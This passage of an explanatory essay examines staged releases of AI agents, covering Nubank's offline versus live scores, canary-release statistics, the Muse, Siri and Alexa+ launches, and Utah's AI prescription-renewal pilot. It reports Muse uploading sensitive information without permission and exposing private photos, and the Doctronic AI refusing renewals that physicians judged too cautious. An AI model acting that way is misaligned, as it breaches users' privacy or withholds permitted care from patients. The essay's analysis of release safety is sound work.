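The versions also differ in what they can do. A delivery lookup improves the judges' scores and pleases customers, so a chart that includes versions with and without one will show a correlation even if the judges are fairly crude. Ranking two versions with similar tools is a harder test of offline scores. The paper has one good example, in which a version with GPT-5 did better than one with GPT-4.1 both offline and with customers.

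The other agents' results suggest that offline scores are a poor guide to the size of a live gain. The debt agent's failures fell by only 3.5 points, but satisfaction with it rose by 40. The credit-limit agent's failures to use the customer's account details fell by about 15 points and its empathy failures by 11, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. Each agent had its own rubrics, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but a team that saw a 15-point improvement offline wouldn't know whether to expect a large live gain or almost none.

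Nubank built the agents, wrote the tests and reported the results, and no outside group has published a replication. The team also kept low-scoring variants away from customers, so nobody knows whether those variants would have done badly. The team could test this by sending 1% of traffic to a few variants that have mediocre scores but pass every safety test.

Offline scores are therefore a sensible way to decide which versions deserve a canary release. They don't justify skipping it.

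### What a canary can miss

At a million conversations a day, a 1% canary handles 10,000. By the rule of three, the bank needs about 30,000 conversations, or three days, for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. For a fault that occurs once in a million, it needs about three million conversations, or 300 days. The table shows how long other combinations take.

| Share of traffic | Fault in 1 of 1,000 | Fault in 1 of 10,000 | Fault in 1 of 1 million |
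|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 hours | 3 days | 300 days |
| 10% | 43 minutes | 7 hours | 30 days |
| 100% | 4 minutes | 43 minutes | 3 days |

Few companies will wait 300 days, and most will have changed the agent several times by then. A canary can't show that an agent meets the bank's limit on irreversible losses, so the limits in code still have to protect customers after the release.

A smaller canary reduces the harm a fault does between its first case and the moment somebody notices. The faulty update in the section on error budgets harmed 5,000 customers in six hours. In a 1% canary, it would have harmed about 50. A smaller canary doesn't reduce the number of people a rare fault harms by the time it first appears. If the fault occurs once in a million conversations, the bank will see about one case per million conversations the new version handles, whatever its share of traffic.

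The bank therefore has to keep the canary small for as long as it takes to discover errors. Suppose a new version sends some replacement cards to old addresses, and a card normally takes ten days to arrive. A three-day canary would end before any customer knew of the error. The bank could wait two weeks, or it could find the fault on the first day by having software compare each delivery address with the one the customer confirmed.

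A canary can't reveal every fault. One run in March won't include the questions people ask in the Christmas rush. A 1% share puts almost no load on the order system, so it wouldn't have exposed the overload that stopped Alibaba's voucher promotion. And if only 0.1% of customers write in a particular language, the canary will have about ten conversations a day in that language, which is too few to show that the agent fails 5% more of them. The bank could include a larger share of these customers, but should then report their results separately.

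### A new model is a new release

Nubank's card agent began skipping customer lookups after the move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, although its tools and customers stayed the same. GPT-4.1 had been inferring a rule that was missing from the instructions, so the team had no reason to suspect a gap. After the team added the rule, the GPT-5 version had fewer failures in every category the judges scored except conciseness.

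A stronger model can therefore raise the average score and still break something that worked. Suppose the old model passes 900 of the bank's 1,000 test conversations and the new one passes 930. The new model may have fixed 70 failures and introduced 40. If five of those 40 are payments to the wrong account, the bank shouldn't release the new model despite its higher score. Engineers should compare the two models case by case and read every conversation that only the old model passed.

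Gupta and colleagues treat a model upgrade like a change to the prompt and keep a separate baseline for each model. But they write that changing one step of a routine doesn't require a new test of the whole prompt. That saves time, but it seems risky for an agent with write actions. The model reads the instructions, routines and tool descriptions together, so a new sentence in one of them can change how the model follows another. A company could run the full test set automatically after every edit and have staff review only the results that changed.

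The size of a change can determine which stages it needs. A corrected date in a help article may need only a replay and a short canary. A new model needs every stage, and it's safer to release it separately from new tools so that engineers can tell what caused any new fault. The company also needs to keep the old model available until the new one has served everyone for a while. This isn't always possible, because model providers retire old versions on their own schedule. A company that starts testing late may therefore have to choose between an untested model and none.

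### Muse, Siri and Alexa+

Deadlines and competitors can push a company to approve an agent that narrowly fails its release requirements. Meta had planned to release Muse in April 2026, but delayed it until 8 September to make it more secure. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, said the extra work let the company "hit the minimum bar we needed to", The Business Times reports. According to NDTV, the bar covered safety, security, privacy and model performance, among other things. Neither report gives the requirements, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

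Employees' reports in the week of the launch were mixed. One employee found Muse so useful on a three-week honeymoon that they called it "the third participant". Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, kept getting logged out, sometimes several times within minutes. Others reported that Muse had uploaded sensitive information without permission or exposed private photos. In the sequence above, even one confirmed exposure during staff tests would stop the release until engineers had found the cause. Meta didn't comment on whether it had done so.

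Meta also had strong reasons not to wait. According to The Business Times, the company expected to spend more than US$130 billion on AI chips and other infrastructure in 2026 and wants revenue from sources other than advertising. The five-month delay shows that safety affected the launch date, but five months may not have been enough.

Muse was first released only in the United States, but a whole country is too large for a canary release. Within six weeks, Muse had an estimated 2.5 million daily users. With that many users, a fault that affected one in a million each day would harm two or three people a day. In a trial with 10,000 users, the same fault would appear about once every 100 days. A slower release might therefore have missed some of the privacy failures that employees later reported, but it would have exposed far fewer people to them.

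In June 2024, Apple announced a more capable Siri that would use personal information and act inside apps, and it advertised these features with new iPhones. In March 2025 it postponed them, and its software chief later said that the first version hadn't reached the quality customers needed. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support the new Siri, which Apple promised to release that year. The delay kept an unreliable agent off people's phones, but it was more embarrassing than necessary because Apple had promised the features before it knew whether they worked.

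Amazon released Alexa+, the AI version of its voice assistant, in waves. By May 2025 it had 100,000 users, compared with 600 million Alexa devices, according to TechRadar's *Alexa+ rollout hits major milestone*. It still lacked some features that Amazon had demonstrated in February. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called agentic tools "primitive" at the time. The company hoped to raise their accuracy from 30% to 60% and eventually above 90%. Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in February 2026, about a year after announcing it.

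Of the three, Amazon came closest to a staged release, giving its assistant few users and limited powers at first. But people who sign up early for a new assistant may be more patient and technically skilled than later users, so their experience is weaker evidence than a canary release to randomly chosen users would provide.

### Utah's prescription renewals

The companies behind these three products decided when to release them, but in Utah a state office supervises the staged release of an AI system that renews prescriptions. Its developer, Doctronic, has permission to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

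A patient proves their identity and sends a photo of the medicine's label. The software compares it with a pharmacy database, and the chatbot asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has physicians gradually reduce their checks:

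- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Other accounts differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would be many more. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample already in the second phase. The office can amend the plan in writing, which might explain the differences.

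Even if the first phase found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% based on 250 patients, or 0.24% based on all 1,250. The final phase would be slow to find rare errors. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and made one serious error each month, a 5% sample would include such an error about once every 20 months. Pharmacists can also send a renewal back to a physician, but they see the prescription and not the whole conversation.

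The taper had not begun by October 2026. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, but in August Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in its first phase. In October, the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician had to approve every renewal.

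Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%. Physicians considered 69% of these decisions appropriate and 31% too cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals, which would reduce unnecessary refusals but could also let through more unsuitable renewals.

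The figures come from a small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody reviewed again the renewals that the first physician had approved. If the results held once the AI sent renewals directly to pharmacies, about 30 of every 1,000 would be ones that neither of two physicians would have approved on the information available. Most of those might be harmless. About three months into the pilot, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and described the disagreements as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk. It also said an outside test had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation, and it included no robust evidence of benefits yet.

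Physicians objected to the plan from early on. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and asked for its immediate suspension in April. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Physician review is a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it doesn't address the later phases, in which the AI would act before anyone checked. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also objects to designs like this one, in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

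The original agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but the list sets no score for moving to the next phase. Utah's newer pilots are stricter. A second renewal pilot, with the company August AI, adds outside evaluators and a formula for choosing lower-risk drugs, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). In its guidance for such pilots, *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state also expects companies to publish the results that led to each phase change and to compare the AI's disagreements with physicians to disagreements among physicians.

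Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments, has the clearest standard for moving between stages. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that two physicians review every prescription in the first phase. To advance to the next phase, the app has to agree with them in at least 95% of cases and miss no case in which a patient doesn't qualify for the drug. Whether a system meets such a standard can depend on how agreement is defined. Doctronic's system, which does a different job, would fail a 95% test if only the first physician's opinion counted, but pass if the second physician could overrule the first.
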